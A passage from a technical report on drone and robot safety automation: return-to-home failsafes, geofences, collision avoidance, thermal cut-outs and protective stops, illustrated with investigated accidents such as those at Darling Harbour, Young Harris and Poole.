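CHIRP's reviewers offered a different explanation in *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 14*. They thought the detailed flight logs suggested that the drone had hit something after the pilot pressed the return button, probably a cable between two pylons as it climbed to its return height. This inference is hard to reconcile with the AAIB's summary, in which the odd behaviour came before the return command. If the reviewers are right, the return function worked as designed and the climb caused the collision.

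The link had not failed in this case, but a lost-link return includes the same climb, and the pilot could not stop it. The reviewers advised pilots who map near power lines to measure the height of the lines above the take-off point beforehand. They also noted that depth is hard to judge from a distance, so a pilot watching the drone climb may not see that a cable is in its way.

### Darling Harbour: a fly-away with the uplink intact

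The routine can also fail by not starting. On 15 January 2021, a pilot was filming over Cockle Bay in Sydney's Darling Harbour with a DJI Inspire 2, a camera drone weighing about 4 kg. Before the day's second flight, the pilot repeated the pre-flight checks, including the satellite signal and the home point. About eight seconds after take-off, the drone tipped forward and accelerated away, and the sticks had no effect. The controller's screen froze and went black. The drone reached its top speed of 94 km/h and shattered a hotel window about 330 m from where it took off. Flying glass slightly injured the person in the room.

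About a second after take-off, strong magnetic interference had disrupted the compass, which began to send false data to the flight controls. An automatic return on the Inspire 2 needs a stored home point, a working compass and a controller signal that has been missing for more than three seconds. Only the home point was in place. DJI told the ATSB that the drone had separate channels for commands going up and data coming down, and the flight log showed that the pilot's commands kept arriving until the crash. The pilot may have taken the black screen for a lost link, but the timer monitored the command channel, which was still working.

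Return to home did not trigger because the uplink never dropped. The compass failure had also disabled the routine, so the return button would not have worked either. The operator's fly-away procedure was to try to regain control or start a return, and then to stop the motors with a stick command. The pilot only tried to regain control with the sticks. The ATSB listed this as a factor that increased risk but not as a cause, since it was unclear whether the drone would have acted on the command to stop the motors.

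DJI said the pilot could have regained control by switching to attitude mode, which doesn't use the compass or satellites. The drone was designed to switch automatically when the compass suffered interference, but only if its camera-based positioning system was also unavailable. That system was working, so the drone stayed in a mode that relied on the faulty compass. At top speed the drone would cover 330 m in about 13 seconds, so a pilot has to know in advance to switch modes. DJI later added guidance on attitude mode to several of its manuals.

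From 2017 to 2020, the ATSB received 94 reports of data-link problems, 55 of them involving DJI aircraft. The manuals for all the DJI types involved described an automatic return, yet 43 of the 55 cases involved a collision with the ground or an obstacle, and seven drones went missing. These figures cannot show how often the return works, because few pilots report a drone that lost its link and came home safely.

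CHIRP has one report of a successful return, though it followed a frozen controller app and not a lost link. A DJI Mavic 4 Pro stopped in mid-air during a mission with 87 waypoints, and the pilot could not change mode. The return button still worked, and the pilot regained control on the way back.

### When the link comes back

When the signal returns, a drone can give control back to the pilot immediately or wait for the pilot to take it back. An ArduPilot plane does one or the other, depending on how long the signal was lost. If the signal returns while the plane is still circling in the first stage, the plane resumes its earlier mode. If it has already started back to its launch point, it keeps going until the pilot moves the mode switch.

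An ArduPilot multicopter also stays in return mode after the signal comes back. If the pilot was using Loiter, ArduPilot's position-holding mode, when the link failed, the switch is still set to Loiter while the drone flies home. To return to Loiter, the pilot has to move the switch to another position and back. Ian found this odd and asked on the forum whether he would have to flip a switch "frantically" until he got control back, and how he would know that the signal had returned.

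A plane that normally stays in return mode when the radio link recovers can leave it if the mode switch moved during the loss. Chris, in *Expected mode after failsafe recovery?*, describes losing a new plane this way. He switched off his radio on purpose to show how well the failsafe worked, and the plane turned for home as expected. His radio would not start up again until he had put all its switches in set positions, which left the mode switch on manual. He wasn't worried, because in all his earlier tests the plane had stayed in return mode when the link recovered. But this time the switch had moved during the loss, so the plane went into manual mode as soon as it received a signal, and Chris realised too late to save it.

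A developer who signs as Tridge replied that this was the expected behaviour because "last command wins". If the autopilot ignored a switch that the pilot had moved, he argued, pilots in other situations would be confused when their choice had no effect. Another user proposed that the plane should stay in return mode until the pilot moves the switch while the link is working. A third objected that the autopilot should honour the mode switch whenever possible, and that pilots should not touch the switch until they are sure they have control.

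The proposal would have saved Chris's plane. ArduPilot already accepts a mismatch between the switch and the mode whenever a pilot leaves the switch alone, which weakens Tridge's worry about it. Chris suggested removing the inconsistency by always applying the switch's position on recovery instead, but he was wary of changing behaviour that many pilots relied on.

The existing rule has one clear advantage, which is that a pilot who sees a drone heading for the wrong place can move the switch while the link is down and take over as soon as the signal returns. ArduPilot has kept the rule and states it explicitly in its current documentation.

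| System | Link recovers during the initial wait | Link recovers during the return |
|---|---|---|
| ArduPilot, planes | Earlier mode resumes | Return continues until the pilot moves the mode switch; a switch moved during the loss takes effect at once |
| ArduPilot, multicopters | No failsafe starts if the signal returns before the timeout | Return continues until the pilot moves the mode switch |
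| PX4, multicopters | Return does not start | By default, the pilot takes over with a quick stick movement or a change of mode |
| Vapor 55 | No homing if the signal returns before the timeout | Joystick has no effect until the pilot gives a "manual" command at the ground station |

Waiting for the pilot to take back control after the link returns makes sense because the signal at the edge of radio range may recover for a second and fail again, and a pilot who has looked away may not be ready to fly. The drawback of these designs is that a pilot who uses the wrong control may conclude that the link is still down.

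### Jamming

A jammer drowns the radio link in noise. The failsafe timer detects only missing signals, so the drone starts its return as if it had flown out of range. If the jammer also blocks satellite signals, the drone may lose the position estimate it needs to find home. PX4 then tries to land, or descends if it has no position estimate at all. An ArduPilot plane switches to dead reckoning after 20 seconds without a satellite fix, estimating its position from its own movement.

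Some newer drones can navigate by camera. DroneXL's *DJI Mavic 4 Pro Advanced Return to Home* (2025) describes a drone that maps its surroundings as it flies and can find its way back without satellites. The reviewer started the return manually from about 89 m away, a far easier test than a long return flight under jamming.

In a war, a successful return can endanger the operator, who is often still close to the home point. Anyone who jams the drone and then follows it home may find the operator there.

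## Collision avoidance and geofences that refuse commands

When a drone flies home or lands by itself, the failsafe routine controls the whole flight. Collision avoidance and geofences usually override only part of a command. The pilot keeps steering, but the drone slows, turns aside or stops if the pilot's command would take it too close to an obstacle or past a stored boundary. Collision avoidance mainly protects the drone, along with whatever it would have hit, while a geofence mainly protects other people, such as the passengers of an airliner coming in to land.

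### Sensing an obstacle

A drone can measure the distance to an obstacle with cameras, lidar or radar. Cameras compare views of the same surface, while lidar times the return of its own laser light and radar does the same with radio waves. DJI's Matrice 400 has all three and an infrared sensor. Cameras need light and visible texture, so DJI warns that they may not work near plain walls, glass or water, or in near-darkness. Lidar doesn't need daylight, but it may miss dark cables less than 12 mm thick, and it detects obstacles less well when the drone flies towards the sun.

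In PX4's *Collision Prevention*, the autopilot divides the space around the drone into 72 five-degree sectors. For each sector, it stores the latest distance reading and its age, or a marker for missing data. When the pilot pushes a stick, the autopilot checks the half-circle of sectors on that side. If the movement would bring the drone too close to anything, the autopilot limits the speed so that the drone can stop at a minimum distance the operator chooses. PX4 measures this distance from the sensor, so the operator has to add room for the propellers.

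PX4's collision prevention treats a sector without sensor data as blocked, so a drone with only a forward sensor cannot fly backwards unless the operator changes a setting to allow flight into unseen space. If all the range data stops for half a second, PX4 halts horizontal movement, and after five seconds it switches the drone to Hold. To move again, the pilot has to turn collision prevention off or select a mode that doesn't use it, such as Altitude. A loose sensor cable could leave a healthy drone hovering while its battery drains. If flight into unseen space is allowed and one of several sensors fails, the drone can fly unchecked in the direction that sensor covered.

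### Why braking limits speed

A drone flying at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so doubling its speed quadruples the distance. At 15 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², it needs 22.5 m.

The formula assumes that the drone brakes at full strength immediately. PX4's developers put the usual lag between commanded and actual speed at 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, and data from an external camera system may be another 0.2 seconds old. The table's last column adds half a second of flight at constant speed.

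| Speed | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | With half a second of lag |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 15 m |
| 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 30 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 50 m |

An autopilot that must stop a drone within the range of its sensors has to limit the drone's speed. If a sensor detects obstacles 17 m away and the operator has set a minimum distance of 2 m, the drone has 15 m in which to stop and can fly no faster than 10 m/s. To fly at 20 m/s, it would have to detect obstacles 52 m away.

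This is probably why the fastest modes switch sensing off. A Matrice 400 flies faster in Sport mode than in Normal mode but does not sense obstacles. PX4's developers likewise suggest disabling collision prevention when high speed is critical and the pilot doesn't need the protection. The pilot therefore loses automatic braking when the drone needs the most distance to stop. Even during an automatic return, if the pilot pushes the stick forward to speed up a Matrice 400, the drone may fly too fast for its sensors and become unable to steer round obstacles.

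### What happens to the stick command

On the Matrice 400, the pilot can set the drone to brake in front of obstacles or to steer round them. When steering round them, the drone plans a path from the stick input and its surroundings, so it goes roughly where the pilot points it. Pressing the pause button interrupts this and makes the drone brake, hover for three seconds and wait for a new command. If the light becomes too poor for the cameras, the drone stops in front of obstacles instead of going round them, and the pilot has to centre the stick before flying on.

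PX4 splits the stick command into one part directed at the nearest obstacle and another at right angles to it, and scales the two separately. It can also turn the command towards a neighbouring sector that is clearly more open, up to a maximum angle that the operator sets. If the maximum is too small, the drone can seem stuck near an obstacle because it accepts only movements that take it away. If the maximum is too large, the drone seems to slide in directions that the pilot didn't command. PX4's developers found 30 degrees a good balance. Designers of ground robots face a similar choice between having the robot stop when people come close and having it steer round them.

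A pilot can cancel either system by changing mode, which puts both at step 2 on the scale of conflict. Changing mode also removes the protection against every obstacle, including ones the pilot hasn't noticed. The off switch in DJI's app has a narrower effect on the Matrice 400, where it turns off obstacle sensing only for manual flight. The drone still uses its sensors during an automatic return or landing.

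### Obstacles that the sensors missed

On the night of 5 March 2020, a Matrice 210 V2 was flying about 590 m from its pilot at Ludlow, in the west of England. The pilot, steering by the drone's camera view, moved the stick to the right, and the drone flew sideways and probably hit a tree. This model's obstacle avoidance could detect objects only in front of the drone, so it could not have detected the tree (AAIB, 2020). Under PX4's default rule, a drone with only a forward sensor could not have flown directly sideways. The rule makes a drone less agile, but it would probably have saved this one.

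Even drones that sense obstacles in every direction can miss power lines. On 20 May 2026, a DJI Mini 5 struck a high-voltage line during a survey in Sutton, south London. AAIB (2026) recorded that the pilot had been flying by camera view and relying on automatic obstacle avoidance, which was "not designed to detect power lines". This account rests largely on the pilot's report. The Matrice 400 has extra sensors, but DJI warns that its lidar and radar may miss sloping power lines while the drone is climbing or descending. CHIRP's reviewers thought that the Mavic at Elmbridge had probably hit a cable while climbing.

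Collision avoidance can also steer a drone into another obstacle. On 4 February 2019, a pilot was using a Matrice 100 to search a drainage channel in Hull for a missing person. AAIB's *DJI Matrice 100* (2019) reports that the collision avoidance system made the drone climb as it approached the water. Climbing made sense as a response to the water, but the system did not account for the branches overhead. The pilot did not correct the flight path in time, and the drone hit the branches and fell into the water. He had 15 hours of flying experience and thought afterwards that he had agreed to fly too close to the water and the trees.

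Some pilots fly with the sensors switched off. After a Mavic Pro 2 hit a tower during filming in August 2020, its operator made propeller guards compulsory for such flights, according to the AAIB's *DJI Mavic Pro 2* (2021). The operator also told its pilots to set up a virtual fence at every site to keep the drone away from known obstacles without having to detect them.

### Landing protection

A drone has to approach the ground to land, so it cannot avoid the ground the way it avoids other obstacles. The Matrice 400 has a separate routine, landing protection, which checks the surface below as the drone descends. The drone lands if the surface looks suitable; otherwise it stops descending and hovers.

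A pilot who is landing by hand can override the check by holding the throttle stick down for at least five seconds, and the drone then lands without obstacle sensing. The long hold presumably guards against accidental overrides, since the pilot is already pushing the stick down to land. During an automatic return, the drone waits for the pilot's confirmation, as the Matrice 4 does.

The check is least reliable over water. DJI warns that the downward cameras may not work properly there and that the drone may not avoid water when landing, so a continuing descent over a lake is not evidence that the surface is safe.

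### PX4's two boundaries

A geofence responds to the drone's position, so it can protect an area that contains nothing for a sensor to detect. The simplest geofence in PX4 is a cylinder around the home point with a maximum radius and height. Operators can also draw areas that the drone must stay inside or keep out of.

PX4's ordinary geofence triggers its action only after the drone has crossed the line, and a drone flying at 15 m/s would go at least 22.5 m further before it stopped. The development version of PX4 therefore has two boundaries, an inner contingency geofence and an outer emergency geofence. The names come from SORA, a risk assessment method that many countries use to approve complex flights. The drone hovers by default at the inner boundary, though the operator can choose a warning, a return or a landing instead. The usual action at the outer boundary is flight termination.

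The gap between the boundaries has to be at least v²/2a at the drone's top speed, with extra room for tailwind, position errors and the time braking takes to build up. This uses a lot of space on a small site. If the outer boundary is 50 m from home and the gap is 30 m, the drone can only work within 20 m of home. If the gap leaves no room, the drone is in breach everywhere, and PX4 does not check for this mistake.

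A pilot can take over at the inner boundary by switching modes and then fly on towards the outer one. If the drone crosses the outer boundary, PX4 carries out the more severe action even though the pilot has taken over. The hover at the inner boundary is a step 2 override, and termination at the outer boundary is step 4. This gives the pilot a chance to correct an error but still protects people beyond the outer boundary, even if this destroys the drone. PX4 disables termination by default, so an operator who selects it also has to change a separate parameter before it will work.

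Cutting a drone's motors when it leaves its geofence may fail to protect people if its position estimate is wrong. On 29 March 2025, one drone in a swarm of 540 at Durham climbed to 196 m, outside its geofence, and its motors cut out automatically. The AAIB reports that the operator, the software developers and the manufacturer all traced the climb to vibrations, possibly from a worn motor, which had corrupted the position and height estimates. The drone came down in a hedge 50 m beyond the 60 m wide strip that the operator had kept clear around the flying area, so the motors had stopped too late, or too high up, for it to land inside the strip.

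A milder action can lead to a crash if the pilot takes over incorrectly. On 27 June 2023, a Malloy T150 crossed its geofence near Lincoln while its pilot was flying in a manual mode, and the drone switched to an automated one. The pilot reduced the throttle and switched back to manual. According to the AAIB, the pilot lost control because the throttle was low when the mode changed, and the drone hit the ground and was destroyed. An autopilot that controls the thrust can hold a drone up with the throttle stick in almost any position, but the stick's position matters again once the pilot returns to manual flight. The operator no longer uses the manual mode.

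### DJI's no-fly zones and their buffers

DJI introduced its own geofencing in 2013, before most countries had detailed drone rules. The strictest areas were its Restricted Zones, around places such as airports, prisons and nuclear power plants. According to the June 2025 manual for the Matrice 400, the drone's motors will not start inside a Restricted Zone, and if it approaches one from outside, it brakes and hovers at the edge.

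If the drone is already flying inside a Restricted Zone, the pilot sees a 100-second countdown, after which the drone lands. The pilot can steer it sideways but, unlike in a low-battery forced landing, cannot slow the descent with the throttle, although both landings are at step 3 of the scale. DJI recommends flying to a safe place before the countdown ends.

DJI surrounded each Restricted Zone with a buffer about 20 m wide to allow for errors in position and braking. A drone that takes off inside the buffer may land on the same spot or fly away from the zone. Once it has left the buffer, it cannot fly back in, so it may be unable to return to its home point.

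After DJI unlocks a geofenced area for a Matrice 400, the drone can enter but cannot fly out again, so it cannot return to a home point outside the area.

### Young Harris: three protections at once

On the morning of 6 May 2021, a pilot was demonstrating a DJI Matrice 300 with a camera and a spotlight to the local sheriff's office at a site next to a prison in Young Harris, Georgia. The *Aviation Investigation Final Report* by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) states that the pilot did not know about the Restricted Zone around the prison and had set his home point inside its buffer. He had flown about 1,500 hours across all aircraft, including 90 on this model.

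He flew the drone west over woodland at 393 ft (120 m). He said it stopped responding to the controls during the spotlight demonstration, and the NTSB does not explain why. About seven minutes after take-off, he started a return to home. The drone flew back but stopped at the edge of the buffer, 56 ft (17 m) short of the home point, and hovered about 7 ft (2 m) above the ground, over a vehicle in the car park.

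While return to home was active, the drone did not respond to the sticks, so the pilot could not steer it to a clear spot. The buffer blocked its way to the home point, and the vehicles underneath prevented it from landing automatically.

The pilot grabbed the landing gear and tried to pull the drone away from the vehicles. The motors increased thrust and the drone held its position, much as it would in a gust of wind. He gave the controller to someone at the demonstration, who tried several times, on his instructions, to stop the motors while he held on with both hands. If the Matrice 300 restricted its in-flight stop command to critical errors, as the later Matrice 400 does, these attempts could not have worked.

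Finally, the pilot reached for the batteries, and a propeller blade struck his right hand several times, damaging tendons and nerves. He held on for several more minutes until the batteries ran out and the motors stopped. The flight log shows a battery installation error at 9 per cent charge. At 7 per cent the drone began a forced landing while something was still pulling on it.

Leaving return-to-home mode would have restored control. According to the log, the pilot left the mode four times, but each time he started the return again within a few seconds. The NTSB does not say why. On the Matrice 400, the same button starts and cancels a return. If the pilot was pressing a button like that repeatedly to get a response, he may have regained control and given it up again without noticing.

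The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the pilot's decision to hold the landing gear in flight, which brought his hand into the rotors. It listed his inadequate pre-flight planning and lack of airspace awareness as contributing factors. It added that he could have cancelled the automatic return and landed the drone manually, and that he should have found the zone while planning and set his home point farther from it. According to the log, the app displayed a Restricted Zone warning when the drone stopped at the buffer, but the pilot said he never saw one.

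This is a fair account of the injury, because a pilot who stood back would have risked only a drone landing on a car. It doesn't explain why an experienced pilot thought he had no other option. Each of the three protections is sensible alone, but the drone accepted a home point it would not be able to reach. Its software had the positions of the home point and the buffer, so a check before take-off could have caught the mistake, as at Ballina.

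PX4's new inner boundary can cause a similar conflict, because PX4 does not check rally points against it. A drone flying to a rally point between the two boundaries will trigger the inner boundary's action before it arrives. By default, it stops and hovers.

### DJI drops its no-fly zones

DJI has since removed the kind of barrier that stopped the Young Harris drone. On 13 January 2025, DJI (2025) began replacing its own zone data in the United States with data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It also turned its Restricted Zones there into Enhanced Warning Zones, where the pilot can fly on after confirming an alert. This lowers the response from step 3 of the scale to step 1.

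DJI had already made the change in the UK and several EU countries, starting in January 2024. It extended the change to all remaining countries in late 2025, starting with consumer and professional drones on 17 November and adding agricultural drones in December (DJI, 2025). The company planned to close its service for unlocking zones in early 2026. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that DJI drones with an EU class label have relied only on official national maps in Europe since January 2026.

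DJI argues that aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for where a drone flies and have never made geofencing compulsory. An FAA spokesperson confirmed that the agency does not require geofencing, according to PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025). DJI also says that pilots with instant approval from the FAA's automated system could still have to wait for DJI to review an unlocking request by hand, even during rescue work. DJI's zones around airports also followed an international standard that didn't always match the FAA's maps.

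DJI says its geofencing was always a tool for education and never for enforcement, but that is hard to reconcile with a drone whose motors will not start inside a zone.

Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) reports that Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticised the change. He wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. DJI said that the earlier change in the EU had produced no evidence of increased risk. Neither side gave figures with these statements, so they do not settle whether the change makes flying less safe.

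Engadget also noted that pilots of drones weighing less than 250 grams can switch off Remote ID, the signal that identifies a drone to the authorities. A DJI drone of this size had damaged the wing of a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles the week before. But that collision happened before DJI changed its US zones, so the old restrictions had not prevented it.

DJI's complaint about delays applies mostly to pilots who have permission to fly and know the rules, while Schulman was more worried about pilots who know less about airspace restrictions, such as the one at Young Harris. With a warning zone around the prison, that pilot's drone could have flown back to its home point, but it could also have flown on over the prison once he dismissed an alert.

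## Overheating, overcurrent and battery-protection limits

Drones and robots monitor their own temperature, current and voltage, and reduce or cut the power when a part gets close to damage. This protects expensive parts and helps prevent fires, but a machine that needs power to stay up may fall as a result.

### How current heats a motor

Current flowing through a motor's windings, which are coils of copper wire, heats them at a rate of I²R, where I is the current and R is the wire's resistance. Because the current is squared, 40 per cent more current produces about twice the heat (1.4² = 1.96). The motor also loses heat to the air, and it does so faster the hotter it gets. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, combine the two effects in a standard model:

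heat gained per second = I²R − (T − Tₐ)/Rₜ

T is the motor's temperature, Tₐ is the air temperature and Rₜ is the motor's thermal resistance, which is higher for a motor that sheds heat poorly. The temperature stops rising when the two terms are equal, so doubling the heat doubles the final rise above the air temperature.

The table shows an illustrative motor that starts at the air temperature of 20 °C and has a limit of 60 °C. At its normal current it settles at 50 °C. In any ten minutes at a constant current, its temperature moves nearly two thirds of the way to the level where it will settle.

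| Current | Heat produced | Final temperature without a limit | Time to reach 60 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1× | 50 °C | Never |
| 40 per cent above normal | 2× | 79 °C | 11 minutes |
| Twice normal | 4× | 140 °C | 4 minutes |

On a 35 °C day, even the normal current would eventually take this motor to 65 °C, so a load that is safe in spring can stop the machine in summer. A motor's torque, or turning force, is roughly proportional to its current, so the heat from carrying a payload also rises with roughly the square of the torque required. The motor also draws current when it holds a joint still, so a robot can overheat while standing still under a load.

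Prolonged overheating can ruin a motor's windings. The documentation for Pupper v3, a small four-legged robot, warns of permanent damage from long runs or heavy payloads. The transistors that switch current to a motor are much smaller than the motor and can burn out in a fraction of a second, so they need a fast limit on current as well as a slow one on temperature.

Batteries also heat up because their cells have resistance. According to *G1 Battery and Charger*, from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, charging the G1 humanoid robot's battery below 0 °C or above 50 °C damages it. A battery left unused for ten days with more than 65 per cent charge also discharges itself to that level to protect itself in storage, so an operator who had charged it fully for an emergency would find about a third of the energy gone.

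### Derating and cut-out

Derating makes a machine slower or weaker but keeps it working, while a cut-out removes all power from a part. Derating suits a motor that warms up over several minutes, because a modest drop in current reduces the heat a lot. A short circuit develops too fast for derating, so only a cut-out will stop it.

Either limit needs a temperature reading, which may be an estimate. Engineered Arts, a British company that builds humanoid robots, estimates motor temperature using a thermal model whose settings include the air temperature. The company's *Can prevent a robot joint from moving* describes how the protection can stop a joint when the estimate reaches a threshold. The settings include hysteresis, a gap between the temperature that triggers a limit and the lower one that releases it. Without it, a joint could switch on and off repeatedly around the threshold.

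If the air temperature setting is wrong, the model can stop a cool motor or let a hot one run. ABB's *Motor temperature too high* (2022), from the manuals for its industrial arms, lists a wrong air temperature, a wrong payload value and a program with too much hard acceleration among the possible causes of an overheating fault. ABB suggests adding waiting time to the program, a manual form of derating.

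### Latching

A latched fault stays set until someone or something resets it, even if the original cause has gone. Without latching, a machine may restart as soon as its sensor reads normal. Roborock's *Error Code E12* describes a robot mower that stops when a wheel motor overheats and resumes mowing automatically once the motor has cooled. The automatic restart is convenient for the owner but could hurt a person clearing a jammed wheel. Roborock tells owners to turn the mower off first.

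Industrial machines are usually stricter. After a *MotorOvertempFault* on a Rockwell Automation motor drive, a program has to issue a reset instruction before the axis can move again. Whoever writes the program therefore decides whether a person has to look at the machine first.

PX4 latches a fault for a different reason. Its failure detector compares the current reported by each motor's speed controller with the current expected for the commanded thrust. If the two differ by too much for too long, for example because a bearing has seized or a propeller has broken, PX4 marks the motor as failed until the drone disarms. PX4's *Motor Failure Recovery* explains that the recovery stops the failed motor, which would then look healthy again. Without the latch, PX4 could repeatedly restart the bad motor, detect the fault and stop it.

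PX4 also treats a motor as failed if its speed controller stops reporting, but that fault clears when the reports resume. The difference makes sense because stopping a motor does not restore missing reports.

By default, PX4 only warns the pilot when a motor fails. In the development version, an operator can set PX4 to stop using the failed motor and keep flying on the others. On a drone with six rotors, one option also stops the opposite rotor to keep the thrust balanced, which reduces total thrust by a third. The drone can then stay up only if its full thrust is more than one and a half times its weight. If PX4 wrongly detects a failure, the thrust stays reduced for the rest of the flight because the detection latches, so the detection thresholds need careful tuning for each type of drone.

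A PX4 developer wrote in the forum thread *Failure of 1 motor on quadcopter* that a six-rotor drone could keep flying after losing one motor, but that a quadcopter would need special handling of its rotation.

### When a machine needs power to stay up

Cutting the power to a hot motor on a test bench is almost always safe because the motor stops. The results are very different in a wheeled robot, a legged robot and a multirotor.

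| Machine | Effect of derating | Effect of a full cut-out | Chance to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot on level ground | Moves more slowly | Stops where it is | Can continue after cooling |
| Legged robot | Moves more slowly, or loses its balance if a leg becomes too weak | Collapses | Can stand up after cooling, if the fall did not damage it |
| Multirotor | Flies more slowly, or sinks if the thrust drops below its weight | Falls | Almost none |

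A multirotor can crash even if its motors restart quickly after a power loss. In December 2017, a Matrice 210 lost power at a height of 84 m and all four motors stopped. They restarted after about a second and the pilot applied full power, but the drone still hit a field at "considerable speed", according to the AAIB.

A robot that is bolted down may still need power to hold itself up. When a joint motor on an ABB arm gets too hot, the robot stops in the "Motors Off" state, according to *Motor temperature too high*, and cannot continue until the motor has cooled. This is normally safe because industrial arms have brakes that hold the joints without power, but many small research arms have no brakes. Trossen Robotics' *Product Warnings* cautions that its arm will collapse if it loses power and may injure someone nearby.

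### Legged and humanoid robots

Legged robots are hard to derate because their motors have to hold them up as well as move them. Qian and colleagues point out that a fixed arm's controller can limit torque, but a walking robot needs that torque to keep its balance, so they tried changing how the robot walks instead.

In one experiment, a four-legged Unitree A1 robot walked at 1 m/s on flat ground while carrying 3 kg. With an ordinary learned controller, the front-left knee motor overheated and the robot stopped after about seven minutes. With a controller that also received the motor temperatures, the robot walked for more than 26 minutes, until its battery was empty, and every motor stayed below 60 °C.

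The researchers had trained this second controller in simulation with a penalty for heating a motor too fast. The permitted rate of heating fell to zero as a motor approached 60 °C. The simulated robot learned to take quicker steps and carry its body higher, which let the same joint torque support more weight.

The researchers trained the ordinary controller themselves, without the temperature penalty, so the result does not show how long Unitree's software would last. The outdoor runs also started at different motor temperatures. Still, the gap is large, so an operator may gain more from a different gait than from a higher temperature limit.

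Owners have described similar shutdowns in ordinary use. Lasca, in *[Unitree Go1] Thermal shutdown*, reported three on one outing with a Go1, another four-legged Unitree robot, which was walking with a 1.5 to 2 kg payload at 27 °C. It shut down again on another day at only 18 °C. Each time, the robot could not stand up until Lasca switched it off and let it cool for 15 to 30 minutes.

Unitree tells operators of its Aliengo robot to lay it down before a long standby, because the battery protection may otherwise shut the robot down when the charge is low, causing it to fall and be damaged.

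A cut-out may also shut down more than the overheated part. In *[Unitree G1 Edu] G1's hardware malfunctioning, mostly on arms*, users of a G1 humanoid reported a "winding overheated" error in one wrist joint that often switched off the whole right arm. They had research to finish within weeks and did not want to send the robot back, so they asked whether they could raise the overheating threshold. Raising it would have kept the arm working, but could have burned out the motor if it really was hot. The same pressure to finish a task led the Dutch police pilot to cancel his drone's return.

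Spot, a four-legged robot made by the American company Boston Dynamics, reports an overheating battery as a "system fault" on the operator's tablet. Boston Dynamics' *Faults* tells operators to follow up on the error message but does not describe how the robot responds. Another type of fault can block further movement commands, and operators can clear some faults of this type through the robot's software. Boston Dynamics' *About Spot* gives an operating range of −20 to 45 °C, but this does not guarantee that the motors will stay cool under every load.

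There is little public evidence of accidents caused by thermal shutdowns in ground robots. Most of it comes from owners' reports and laboratory tests, and none of those described here involved an injury. Such falls may be more common or more harmful than this evidence suggests, because an owner whose robot collapses in a field has no obvious reason to publish a report. The cause can also be hard to prove. In the PX4 forum thread *Motor and Current Anomaly and VTOL Crashed*, a user's drone fell after one motor stopped responding. The user suspected overheating, but the flight log neither confirmed nor ruled it out.

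### Poole: a speed limit the pilot did not know about

Derating can lead to the loss of a drone, even though it seems safer because it keeps the motors turning. This happened at Poole, on the south coast of England, on 19 November 2020. According to the AAIB's *DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022), a pilot was flying a two-battery Matrice 210 over the town for a police operation. The forecast wind was 24 mph from the north-west, just under DJI's limit of 27 mph (12 m/s). The target was 500 m to the south-east, so the drone would have to fly home against the wind.

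The crew had just changed both batteries. Twenty-four seconds after take-off, one of them lost its connection, probably because nobody had pushed it fully into place, and the other had to supply all the power. The drone's reading of its total charge dropped from 97 to 48 per cent, which triggered a limit on how far it could tilt.

A multicopter tilts to fly forward, so limiting its tilt also limits its speed. The drone's tilt stayed below 15 degrees apart from brief peaks of up to 18, compared with a normal maximum of 25. DJI told the AAIB that the restriction was "to ensure flight safety", but could not supply the battery level that triggers it, the exact tilt limit or the resulting top speed. The restriction is probably meant to reduce the load on the battery, since fast flight demands more power than hovering. When one battery does the work of two, it carries twice the current, which produces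 four times the heat in its cells.

A multicopter's forward push grows with the tangent of its tilt, and air resistance grows roughly with the square of its speed, so a 15-degree limit would reduce the drone's normal top speed from 35.8 or 38 mph (DJI gave both figures) to an estimated 27 to 29 mph. The flight data fit this estimate. About six and a half minutes into the flight, the drone was leaning 13 degrees into a 33 mph wind and drifting backwards at 7 mph, so it was flying at 26 mph through the air. The wind varied mainly between 25 and 35 mph and peaked at 39 mph.

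The pilot could not have known this from his screen or the manual. The disconnected battery still showed 97 per cent, and the app did not display the total. DJI said the app had shown a message telling him to land as soon as possible, but he remembered only a battery communication error. Messages disappeared after a few seconds and made no sound. When the wind exceeded DJI's limit, the app repeated its earlier advice to "fly with caution".

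The wind pushed the drone past the 500 m maximum distance that the crew had set in the app. The pilot started a return to home, but the drone could not make progress. He then selected Sport mode, as his operator's emergency procedure suggested, expecting a top speed of 51 mph. With two cameras fitted, the top speed was about 40 mph, and the tilt limit still applied in Sport mode. Changing modes also cancelled the return, and neither he nor his observer could restart it.

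The radio link failed when the drone was 806 m away, and the wind also prevented the automatic lost-link return. Ten minutes after take-off, with 23 per cent left in the working battery, the drone began to land by itself. It hit the wall of a house and came to rest on a first-floor balcony. Nobody was on the balcony, but the AAIB noted that the propellers could have seriously injured someone.

The tilt limit was at step 3 on the scale of conflict because the pilot could steer the drone but not cancel the limit. The AAIB calculated that a drone capable of 38 mph would not have drifted away, but nobody tested whether this one could sustain that speed on a single battery, so removing the limit might not have saved it. The safest response was to land soon after the battery failed, while the drone was still close.

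The AAIB recommended that DJI describe the tilt limit in the manual, including the speed and battery level involved. It also asked that safety messages come with a sound and that pilots get a clear instruction to land when the wind exceeds the limit. CHIRP's reviewers asked in *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 5* (2022) whether manufacturers disclose enough about how their control logic works. The operator replaced its Matrice 210s with Matrice 300s, which display the wind speed and will not start their motors until a safety clip holds the batteries in place.

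## Protective stops in robots on the ground

A robot shuts off an overheating motor mainly to protect the motor. Industrial robots also stop to protect the people around them, and the rules for those stops give people far more power to halt a machine than to make it move. The rules largely assume that a robot is safe once it stops. This is usually true on a factory floor, but it may not be when the robot is pressing on someone, operating on a patient or standing in a road.

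### Protective stops and emergency stops

In a protective stop, the machine's own safety system halts it, for instance when someone breaks the beams of a light curtain across the entrance to a robot's work area. A person starts an emergency stop, usually by hitting a red button. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current edition of the safety standard ISO 10218-1 for industrial robots, has separate clauses for these two stops and for the normal stop, which ends ordinary work. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, describes the normal stop as a way to reduce misuse of the emergency stop.

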